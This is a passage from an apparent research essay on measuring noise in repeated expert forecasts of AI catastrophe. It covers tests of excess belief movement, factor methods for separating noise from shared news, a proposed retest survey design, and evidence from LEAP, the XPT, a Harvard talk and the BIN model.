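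If someone starts at 10% and updates rationally, the squared changes in their estimate should add up to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, on average by the time the outcome is clear. A swing from 5% to 15%, or back again, adds 0.1², or 0.01, so nine such swings reach that total. If the person then returns to 10%, they are exactly as uncertain as they were at the start, so no reduction in uncertainty matches this movement.

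Independent noise makes expected movement exceed the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the noise in each answer has a variance of σ², every step adds 2σ² to the expected movement, one σ² for each of the two answers. The expected reduction in uncertainty doesn't change if σ² is the same at the beginning and end. Suppose an expert's true score stays at 10% and the noise in each answer is 0.5 in log-odds, or about 4.5 percentage points at that level. Each new answer adds about 0.004 to the movement. In a monthly survey, noise alone would bring this expert's total movement to 0.09, the entire initial uncertainty, in less than two years.

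Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 forecasters who estimated the probabilities of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their estimates over time. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This figure includes the events' outcomes, which the researchers added to the end of each series of estimates. Without the outcomes, the excess was 32%.

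Excess movement was also a lasting trait of individual forecasters. The correlation between a forecaster's excess movement in one half of a year and in the other half was 0.23 overall, and 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts.

Noise would need a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on average, and 13 points for forecasts near 50%, to produce the whole 20% excess. Augenblick and Rabin consider this implausibly large for measurement error. But the Dutch men who estimated their chance of living to 80 had a standard error of about 13.5 points, so noise this large occurs in some surveys. It is less likely in a forecasting project where people could choose when to revise an estimate, since many would have started from their previous number.

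Excess movement can also arise without noise, when people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already knew (base-rate neglect). In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a person who overweighted each new piece of evidence by 15% in log-odds moved 16% too much, and one who lost 5% of their accumulated log-odds before each update moved 14% too much. Either mistake alone could explain most of the 20% excess.

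Overreaction is a particular concern with AI because relevant news often comes in small pieces. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An expert who raises their estimate a little too much after every new AI model could fail the test even if they would always give the same answer when shown the same evidence. Underreaction has the opposite effect and can hide noise, so an expert with inconsistent answers could still pass.

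The order of the changes also helps separate noise from a real change of mind. If noise is independent from one answer to the next, an unusually high answer will probably be followed by a lower one. When true scores don't move, successive changes correlate at −0.5. Base-rate neglect and lasting overreaction produce much weaker reversals. However, an expert who overreacts to a headline and corrects the mistake a month later will look the same as one whose answer was high by chance.

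#### Why the test works better for groups

The equation holds only on average, so a perfectly rational person can move more than it predicts through bad luck. Suppose someone stays at 10% until the outcome is clear. Nine times out of ten they drop to 0%, a movement of 0.01, and one time in ten they jump to 100%, a movement of 0.81. The average is 0.09, though neither outcome is close to it. Other people may receive a long series of contradictory reports, each of which would change any reasonable reader's estimate.

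Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in one person's estimates would be suspicious, whatever the pattern of evidence. If a Bayesian starts at 10%, there is less than a 5% chance that their total movement will exceed about 1.64. Reaching that total would take 164 swings between 5% and 15%, or nearly 14 years of monthly surveys. Augenblick and Rabin expect the true limit to be lower, but even half as many swings would take almost seven years.

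Good and bad luck tend to cancel out in a large group. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their standard statistical test only if total movement, the sum of squared changes across all the series, is at least 3. About 250 experts with true scores of 10% and noise of 0.5 in log-odds would reach this total by answering four times each, which gives 750 changes. If their true scores were 2%, the same noise would produce much less movement, and they would need more than 15,000 changes.

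The test has trouble with small probabilities because it measures movement by squaring changes in probability. A person who starts at 1% has a limit of 0.0099, and a swing between 0.5% and 2% adds only 0.000225, so they could quadruple or quarter their estimate 44 times before reaching the limit. Augenblick and Rabin show that the same equality holds if we measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy and movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, about five swings would reach the limit. This version suits estimates of AI catastrophe better, although an answer of exactly 0% followed by any higher number would count as infinite movement.

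A large group also offers less protection against surprising news when everyone is answering the same question. Augenblick and Rabin had 291 events, so surprising news about one of them could not distort the whole result. In a survey about AI catastrophe, researchers can observe only one history. If alarming and reassuring discoveries gave every expert good reason to raise and lower their estimates repeatedly, the whole panel could fail the test. Researchers therefore need some way to remove the movements that experts share.

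### Removing what forecasters have in common

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, developed such a method for economic forecasts. They assume that each forecast has the form

forecast = personal average + sensitivity × common movement + noise.

The personal average reflects how pessimistic each person generally is. The common movement reflects news that reaches everyone, and the sensitivity is how strongly each person reacts to it. Whatever remains is noise. There can be several common movements, called factors, and each person can have a different sensitivity to each one.

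In the simplest version, researchers use the panel's average to estimate the movement its members share. They then fit a line that predicts one person's answers from that average and treat each answer's distance from the line as noise. The table shows an invented panellist whose answers tend to be twice the panel's average.

| Survey | Panel average | Panellist's answer | Answer predicted by the line | Difference (points) |
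|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 7% | 8% | −1 |
| April | 5% | 13% | 10% | +3 |
| July | 7% | 15% | 14% | +1 |
| October | 6% | 9% | 12% | −3 |

From January to April the panellist's estimate rose by 6 points. The panel average rose by 1 point, which accounts for 2 of those 6 because this panellist reacts twice as strongly as the average member. The other 4 points count as noise. Four surveys are far too few, since a line can fit four points closely by chance and make the noise look too small. Juodis and Kučinskas included only people with at least 20 forecasts, and dates with at least 20 forecasters.

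A single survey can't separate noise from lasting disagreement. From the January survey alone, we couldn't tell whether the panellist's 7% reflected a lasting worry, a strong reaction to recent news, or an unusually high answer that day. Only repeated answers show whether people who were above average in January still are in April.

Juodis and Kučinskas applied the method to about 6,000 forecasts of US inflation from the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. At the middle of that range, it accounted for a quarter of the variance in a typical forecaster's answers over time. The level of noise was also a personal trait, since people who were noisy when forecasting one quarter ahead tended to be noisy at other horizons too.

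Noise made up roughly 10% to 30% of forecasters' mean squared error. For forecasts up to two quarters ahead, it was about as important as bias. Its share was smaller for longer forecasts, mainly because the statistical procedure selected more factors for them, and each additional factor leaves less to count as noise.

The average forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and Juodis and Kučinskas calculated how much of this advantage came from cancelling noise. For inflation one quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 4.46 for individual forecasts and 1.99 for the average, a difference of 2.47. Noise made up 1.52 (34.1%) of the individual error, so cancelling it accounted for about 62% of the difference. Across all horizons, this share ranged from about 20% to 60%, and the rest came from biases that partly cancelled each other.

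Calculating these shares of error required the actual inflation figures, but estimating the noise did not. The method could therefore estimate noise in forecasts for 2100 long before anyone knows the outcome. However, noise as the method defines it differs from occasion noise in two ways that matter for AI.

The method counts private information as noise. If an expert at an AI company sees an alarming test of an unreleased model and raises their estimate, the rest of the panel will not raise theirs, so the method treats a well-founded change as an error. Juodis and Kučinskas could check for this by testing whether the supposed noise predicted actual inflation. It hardly did, which suggests that the noise contained little useful knowledge. No such check is possible for AI catastrophe.

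The other difference is that the method leaves out errors that people share. If a frightening film makes the whole panel more pessimistic for a month, the method attributes the change to the common factor, even though the film contained no evidence. The estimate of occasion noise can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether private knowledge or shared moods have the larger effect.

Collecting 20 answers from each person is a more immediate obstacle. An annual survey of AI experts would take two decades. A monthly survey would take less than two years, but few busy experts would agree to it, and those who did would soon memorize their usual answer.

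### A retest design for an AI catastrophe survey

Three well-designed sessions could give researchers most of what they need to measure noise in estimates of AI catastrophe. They could ask each expert about one precisely defined event, such as AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, in January, a few weeks later, and in the summer.

#### Timing and hidden repeats

Half the experts, chosen at random, should wait one week between the first two sessions, and the other half should wait four. Answers should agree more closely after one week than after four if people are repeating numbers from memory or if news is changing their minds. A difference between the groups would therefore not show which was happening, but similar results would suggest that neither matters much. The summer session makes it possible to use Heise's formula and gives memories several months to fade.

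In every session, the key question should appear twice among some 25 others about pandemics, nuclear war, and different kinds of damage from AI, so that experts find it harder to remember their first answer. No new evidence about AI will reach them in the minutes between the two answers, so any difference must come from noise or wording. MATILDA's *Reliability for single item measures* describes a similar approach for feelings such as enthusiasm, which can change within hours. Researchers take some measurements very close together, so that the true value has little time to change.

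Comparing repeats within a session with repeats a week apart also shows how much a person's answers vary from day to day. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds within a session and 0.5 between sessions, the variances are 0.09 and 0.25. The difference of 0.16, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.4, comes from things that last through a session but change within a week, such as mood or a recent conversation about AI. A small part may be real learning.

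At the end of the second session, researchers should ask experts to recall their answers from the first. If those who recall correctly are also much more consistent, memory is probably inflating the measured reliability.

#### Parallel wordings

The two versions of the question within a session should describe the same event in different words. One could ask for the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the other for the probability that it does not. A consistent expert who answers 4% to one will answer 96% to the other, so the log-odds will differ only in sign. The three wordings in the AI Impacts survey would not work here because they describe different events.

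Some people consistently answer the two wordings differently, which is not occasion noise. Researchers can detect this by asking both wordings in every session. If an expert's estimate is 0.4 higher in log-odds under one wording in January and again in February, the gap probably reflects the wording. If it is 0.4 higher in January and 0.3 lower in February, the gap is more likely to be noise. Researchers should randomize the order of the wordings so that tiredness at the end of a session isn't mistaken for an effect of wording. Anyone who answers 4% to both versions has almost certainly misread one of them, and researchers should report such cases separately.

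#### What has the expert learned?

In later sessions, the survey should follow the key questions by asking whether experts have learned anything relevant since the last session, what it was, and whether it made a catastrophe seem more or less likely. If these questions came first, experts might change their estimates to match their explanations.

Suppose the differences between January and February estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71 in log-odds among experts who report learning nothing, and 0.90 among those who report learning something. Dividing 0.71 by √2 gives a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for a single estimate. If both groups are equally noisy, noise accounts for 0.50 of the second group's variance of 0.81. The remaining 0.31 suggests real changes of mind with a standard deviation of about 0.55.

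Experts' explanations for changing their estimates are imperfect evidence, because experts may forget what influenced them or mention a famous event that had no effect. A useful check is whether their estimates moved in the direction they described. If half of those who say the news was alarming have lowered their estimates, the explanations are weak evidence of a real change of mind.

#### Analysis and sample size

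The response format must stay the same throughout. Experts should be able to type any number, including values far below 1%, because a coarse scale would hide the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, found that attitude questions with more response options tended to be more reliable, but in the probability studies described earlier, seven-point scales contained less random error than percentages.

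Researchers should then convert the answers to log-odds and subtract the average change between sessions, which may reflect news that reached everyone. They can use the remaining differences to calculate the standard error of measurement. They should report this error alongside the retest correlation, and give it separately for experts with estimates below and above 1%. They should also show how much the results depend on the value they substitute for answers of 0%.

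The table gives 95% confidence intervals for different numbers of experts, assuming a true retest correlation of 0.7 and true noise of 0.5 in log-odds.

| Experts who complete both sessions | Interval for the correlation | Interval for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.54 |

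About 200 experts would be a sensible target. A sample of 50 would be too small to distinguish fairly good reliability from mediocre reliability, and doubling the sample from 200 to 400 would bring only a modest gain. The intervals are based on the assumption that differences are normally distributed. If a few people make very large jumps, the interval for the noise could easily be twice as wide, which is another reason to survey more than 50.

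Some experts will drop out, so the researchers might need to invite 300 to the first session to keep 200. Experts willing to answer the same survey three times may not be typical. *Estimating Test-Retest Reliability in the Presence of Self-Selection Bias and Learning/Practice Effects* points out that people who choose to retake an admissions test usually differ from other test-takers. The researchers should at least compare the January answers of those who stayed and those who left.

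Taking part in a survey can also change what people think. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that answering one wave affected people's later answers to at least some questions. An expert who first puts a number on AI catastrophe in January may think about it more before the February survey. Researchers could detect this effect by asking a fresh group of experts the same questions in February. If the fresh group's answers resemble those from January while the returning experts' answers have shifted, taking the January survey probably caused the shift.

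Readers could use the resulting noise figure to judge changes in one person's estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, two answers from someone whose underlying view has not changed will differ by less than 1.39 in 95% of cases. An expert who said 5% in January would later have to say more than 17%, or less than 1.3%, before noise became an unlikely explanation. If the expert had answered on four separate days in January and four in July, with independent noise each time, a rise in the average from 5% to 9.5% would be enough.

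## How stable are the same people's forecasts about AI and AI catastrophe?

At least five projects have asked the same people about AI's future more than once. The groups' averages and medians often moved little, while individual answers moved much more. None of the projects set out to measure noise, and in each one people had some reason to change their minds between their first and last answers.

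| Who | Gap | Question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters | 9 months | AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies | Experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels |
| 169 people in a 2022 forecasting tournament | 4 months of debate | Risks to humanity, including extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Neither side moved the other much |
| 22 people in a 2023 follow-up project | 8 weeks of debate | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Medians went from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20% |
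| 49 AI researchers | About 3 years | Arrival of high-level machine intelligence | Aggregate date went from 2062 to 2076 |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | About an hour | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | Median went from 40–60% to 60–80% |

### Stable medians and stable individuals

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. A month later the same five, in the same order, say 10%, 1%, 30%, 5% and 2%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9.6% both times. But the expert who first gave the highest answer now gives the second-lowest, and the rank correlation between the two sets of answers is −0.2. The group's forecast can therefore look unchanged even when every expert has given a different number.

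Something similar, though less extreme, happened among AI researchers who took a survey in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted all 352 of them again in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and 84 replied. Respondents considered the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" (scored 2) to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" (scored −2). Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average score went from 0.478 in 2016 to 0.472 in 2019.

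The published standard errors suggest that individual scores were much less steady. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of people gives a standard deviation, which comes to 0.71 for the 2016 scores and 0.76 for the changes between the two years. If the scores were equally spread in both years, the correlation between a researcher's two scores was about

1 − 0.76²/(2 × 0.71²) = 0.43.

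With 68 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. If the two scores had been unrelated, the standard deviation of the changes would have been 1.0. A researcher's second score was therefore only about a quarter closer to their own first score than to a random colleague's.

This correlation alone doesn't show how much of the change was noise. It could result from a reliability of 0.43 if the researchers' true scores had kept their order perfectly, or from a reliability of about 0.7 combined with a stability of about 0.6. Over three years, many researchers could have changed their minds for good reasons.

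Zhang and colleagues also compared forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. For the 49 people whose answers could be matched across surveys, the date at which the aggregate forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of stability because even a 14-year shift is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small group. In the full surveys, whose respondents were mostly different people, the date moved only from 2058 to 2060. That comparison is also imperfect, since the new respondents in 2019 were asked about an easier milestone.

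The result for the 49 also depended on the answer format, which was the same for each person in both years. The 27 who gave a number of years for a stated probability had a median of 47 years for a 50% chance in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, so they expected the technology slightly sooner. Among the 22 who gave a probability for a stated number of years, the median probability of arrival within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Most of the researchers therefore didn't share the aggregate shift of 14 years.

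When the 27 researchers estimated how long it would take to reach a 90% chance, their median was 97 years in 2016 and 100 years in 2019, but their mean fell from 11,315 years to 625, so at least one researcher's answer must have dropped by more than 10,000 years. Someone who gives such a large number may only mean "probably never", so the drop may have had little to do with what that researcher believed about AI.

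### Movement in both directions

LEAP has repeated a question with a larger group and a shorter gap between forecasts. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, and the researchers used these to calculate an expected level. For example, a panellist who assigned 50% each to levels 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

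According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one.

If the changes were roughly normally distributed, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. This is approximate because the same calculation gives a smaller average rise than the panel actually had. Even so, a typical individual change was several times larger than the experts' average change of 0.20.

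Staying within one level is also an easy test to pass. An expert who was certain in 2025 that AI would be like electricity, and certain in 2026 that it would be like agriculture, would still count as staying within one level. How much stability the 74% shows depends on how much panellists differ from each other. If their expected levels had a standard deviation of 1, two different panellists would be within one level of each other 52% of the time, and the retest correlation would be about 0.6. If the standard deviation were 0.7, two different panellists would be that close 69% of the time, and the correlation would be only about 0.2.

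All the panellists lived through the same nine months of AI news, and on average they raised their forecasts, but 29 people lowered theirs by more than a level. Noise is an obvious explanation, because random variation would produce large falls as well as large rises.

But people can change their minds in opposite directions for good reasons. The events of those months might lead a sceptical panellist to raise their forecast, while one who expected even faster progress should lower theirs. An economist might learn that companies are slow to adopt AI, while an engineer at an AI company sees an impressive unreleased model. Some panellists may also have thought harder about the question the second time and corrected a mistake.

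A third round would help distinguish these explanations, because changes caused by noise tend to partly reverse. People who had moved up one level more than the panel average would, on average, lose half of that rise if it was pure noise and keep it if they had changed their minds for lasting reasons.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts from LEAP's first three waves to the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed, and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. But each forecaster had answered each question only once, so the 51% includes occasion noise. If 30% of the variance between experts' single answers were noise, about 15 of those 51 percentage points would be noise rather than lasting disagreement.

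The repeated question was about the size of AI's impact rather than its danger. A level 10 technology, one as important as the rise of humans, could make people prosperous or wipe them out, so two panellists who both choose that level may have opposite views about catastrophe. The estimates of AI catastrophe from LEAP's ninth wave would be a better basis for a retest.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams and could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other's views in four months. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few people changed their minds,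 even among the most active participants. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The gap between two groups can last even if their members change their answers, because individual changes within each group can cancel out. A lasting gap also doesn't show that people measured their own beliefs precisely. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which would make their forecasts repeatable without improving them.

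The group forecasts moved a little. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that superforecasters became more sceptical about AI risk during the debates. AI specialists still ended up somewhat closer to them, so the specialists' estimates must have fallen further. General existential-risk experts showed no clear pattern.

McCluskey also reports a change in his own estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity. He raised it from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion might count and the organisers agreed. The 200-fold increase came from learning what the question covered, but a researcher who had only the two numbers could easily mistake it for noise or for a change in his beliefs about the world.

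Several features of the tournament could have made answers more stable than in an ordinary retest. One participant wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then they had forgotten the details and could only consult their notes. People who rely on notes are likely to repeat their earlier reasoning, and perhaps their earlier number. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

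The scoring may also have made forecasts more stable. Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so the organisers scored long-range answers by how close they were to the median of other participants, excluding anyone the forecaster had interacted with. This gave people a reason to predict what others would say, and a person's guess about the median may change less than their own view of the risk.

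#### Twenty-two pairs of forecasts

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up with a smaller group in April and May 2023. It included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and estimating the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below 1 million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion.

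The sceptics' median moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but ten of the 11 sceptics changed their number between their first and last forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues published for every participant.

| First | Last | Change in log-odds | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | −0.42 | Increased after a discussion, then reduced because regulation might slow AI |
| 1.5% | 1% | −0.41 | Matched to the person's own calculation for another question |
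| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | – |
| 0.4% | 1.1% | +1.02 | Danger during a transition to AI supremacy; AI might not care about humans |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.69 | Earlier forecast was deliberately cautious |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | +0.18 | Uncertainty about AI's development |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.69 | Closer reading of the definition; AI developers' own worries |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | −1.61 | None for the initial fall; then a small rise towards other people's forecasts |
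| 0.05% | 0.07% | +0.34 | 77 years is a long time |
| 0.000001% | 0.0001% | +4.6 | Two tenfold increases, the second with little reasoning |
| 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | +6.9 | Typing error |

The last two people account for 90% of the total squared movement in log-odds among all 22 participants, although neither ever put the risk above one in a million. One of them had made a typing error, but its size is unclear because the participant gave the original forecast as one in ten million, 100 times the figure in the published table. A researcher who analysed all 22 people in log-odds would mostly be measuring how these two wrote down tiny numbers.

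For the other 20 participants, the changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.59. If all of this variation were noise, the standard error of measurement would be 0.59/√2, or 0.42. That is between the rough figures for students answering general-knowledge questions (0.38) and Dutch men estimating their chances of survival (0.54). The correlation between first and last forecasts is 0.94 among the worried experts and 0.86 among the remaining nine sceptics. Pooling the two groups would raise the correlation to 0.98, but only because the researchers had recruited people with very different views.

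This 0.42 would be higher than the real noise if many of the changes were well founded. It could also be too low, because participants were revising a forecast they had already posted rather than answering afresh, and a person whose opinion varies from week to week may still see no reason to edit an old forecast. Six of the 22 left their number unchanged.

The reasons people gave suggest that the changes had a mixture of causes. At least six of the 16 people whose forecasts changed didn't mention any new evidence about AI. One had mistyped, and another gave no explanation. The participant who went from 0.2% to 0.1% had worked through a series of questions about the steps leading to catastrophe and reached a probability about 100 times lower than their original forecast. They had kept the forecast higher partly because the future is so hard to predict and partly because they disliked answering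 0%. This person evidently had two very different estimates at the same time, and the one a survey recorded would depend on how they arrived at their answer.

The participant who made the two tenfold increases had a good reason for the first. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realised this meant the forecast was already too low, since a Bayesian never expects their estimate to rise on average. They later made the second increase "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

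The size of a change was a poor guide to whether it had a good explanation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds could easily produce changes of up to 1.39. Only one of the 20 participants changed their forecast by more than that, and they gave no reason for lowering it from 0.1%. One worried expert's drop from 60% to 30%, a change of 1.25, was small enough to be noise, but the expert explained that public and political concern had made governments more likely to slow AI research.

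Comparing only first and last forecasts also misses changes in between, so someone who changed their mind several times and ended up where they started would look as if they had never moved. The participant who ended at 0.02% had apparently gone down to 0.01% before doubling the forecast because most other people's were higher. At least two others raised their forecasts and then lowered them.

#### Why six of the worried experts moved down

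Six of the 11 worried experts lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so independent noise alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

Regression to the mean is a possible alternative explanation, since these experts had high estimates, but it occurs when researchers select people because of an answer that was high partly by chance. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the worried experts because they were expected to give high forecasts, not because of their first answers in the project. The sceptics had qualified by putting the probability of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the XPT, so any regression among them should have happened mostly before the follow-up began. Two of them started the follow-up at 1.5% and 3%, but the new question also covered collapse,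 which justified a somewhat higher answer.

Shared news better explains at least some of the falls. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six experts said this response, or the prospect of regulation, had made them less worried, so the sceptics' arguments were not what lowered their forecasts during the debates.

### One evening at Harvard

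The shortest gap between forecasts in these projects was about an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of highly advanced AI. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on identical surveys that audience members completed before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

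About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. The median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

The six people who moved down give only a rough estimate of the noise. If noise moves equal numbers of people up and down, and the event made nobody less worried, then six of the upward moves were also noise and the event persuaded the other 23 people. But some people may have moved down because of Kestin's counterarguments, for example that AI systems trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. The event may also have hidden some noise, because a person who would otherwise have given a lower answer by chance might have been persuaded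 just enough to stay in the same range.

Day-to-day noise would be hard to detect in this survey anyway. After an hour, most people can remember which of seven ranges they chose. The ranges are also so wide that a change from 42% to 58% would not register, although a change from 59% to 61% would, because it crosses a boundary. Social pressure could also have pushed answers up, since people had just heard one of the two researchers running the survey argue that the danger was extreme.

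Regression to the mean could create a false impression of persuasion if researchers looked only at people who started with low estimates. Suppose answers have a reliability of 0.7 and the audience's mean is 50%. People who first choose 5–20%, with a midpoint of 12.5%, would on average answer

50 + 0.7 × (12.5 − 50) = 23.75%

the second time, even if they slept through the talk. That is a rise of 11 points.

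Kestin and Soares found little sign of this, because people's first answers did not significantly predict who moved. Familiarity with the subject was a better predictor. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine moved up and none moved down, with an average rise of 12 points. If those moves were pure noise, the chance of all nine being upwards would be 1 in 512. The ten self-described experts moved less: two went down and none went up. However, the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event. Some people who found the arguments surprising may have realised how little they had known and rated their familiarity lower, which would exaggerate the link.

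Regression to the mean could also have affected the whole audience. If some people came because they felt unusually worried about AI that week, their first answers would have been higher than usual. Their worry would tend to fade over the following weeks with or without the talk. This effect is probably small over a single hour, but it would distort a follow-up survey a month later.

A control group would have solved most of these problems. The organisers could have randomly assigned half of the volunteers to hear an unrelated talk between the two surveys. Memory, noise and regression to the mean would have affected both halves about equally, so the difference between their average changes would have shown the effect of the event, including any social pressure. The share of the control group whose answers moved up or down would also have given a direct estimate of how often people change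 their answer within an hour when they learn nothing new about AI.

### The missing retest

No published study appears to have asked the same people for the probability of an AI catastrophe twice within a few days, in the same words and without trying to persuade them in between. Respondents to the Harvard survey answered twice within a short enough period, but they heard a talk in between. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public twice, but it changed the answer format in between. The amount of occasion noise in probability estimates of AI catastrophe is therefore unknown.

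LEAP is well placed to measure occasion noise. Murphy and colleagues report that panellists already answer a survey every month, and that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. The institute could ask some panellists to answer one catastrophe question again a week later, which would take only a few minutes.

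## Does less noise mean better forecasts, and what reduces it?

Less noise makes forecasts more accurate if nothing else changes, because noise adds directly to squared error. The benefit is large only if noise was a large part of the error. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, noise, broadly defined, seems to have been the largest part of the error.

### Bias, information and noise

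Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, analysed that tournament with their BIN model. They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 25%. One who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is biased because it is too high on average.

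A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary from round to round, but usefully, because they track the outcomes. Another forecaster sees two tosses, only one of which counts, and wrongly believes that both do. This person says 100% after seeing two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, so there is no bias. The variance of the forecasts is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcomes (1 if both tosses that count are heads, 0 otherwise) is only 0.0625, the same as for the forecaster who saw only the first toss. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

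With enough outcomes, researchers can therefore separate the three components:

- bias = average forecast − frequency of the event
- information = covariance between forecasts and outcomes
- noise = variance of forecasts − information

The full model applies these definitions on an unbounded scale, similar to log-odds, because probabilities near 0% or 100% leave little room for noise. It also assumes that forecasters don't know how noisy they are. A forecaster who knew and compensated by moving every forecast towards the base rate would look like a less informed forecaster with no noise.

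The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning and some to teams that could debate their forecasts. Each year they also gave the most accurate 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and let them work together. Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The table shows how much each component lowered that score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

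| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
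| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Less noise contributed most to better accuracy in every comparison. This is most surprising for the training, which the organisers designed to reduce biases such as base-rate neglect. It is less surprising for the superforecasters, because the organisers selected them for accuracy and a very noisy forecaster is unlikely to be among the most accurate 2%. Their low noise therefore does not show what would happen if other people became less noisy.

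The shares are approximate. The model's fitted values for untrained individuals imply a Brier score of about 0.24, but their actual score was 0.19, so the model overestimates their errors. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects the model leaves out, although the model recovered the right values in their simulations.

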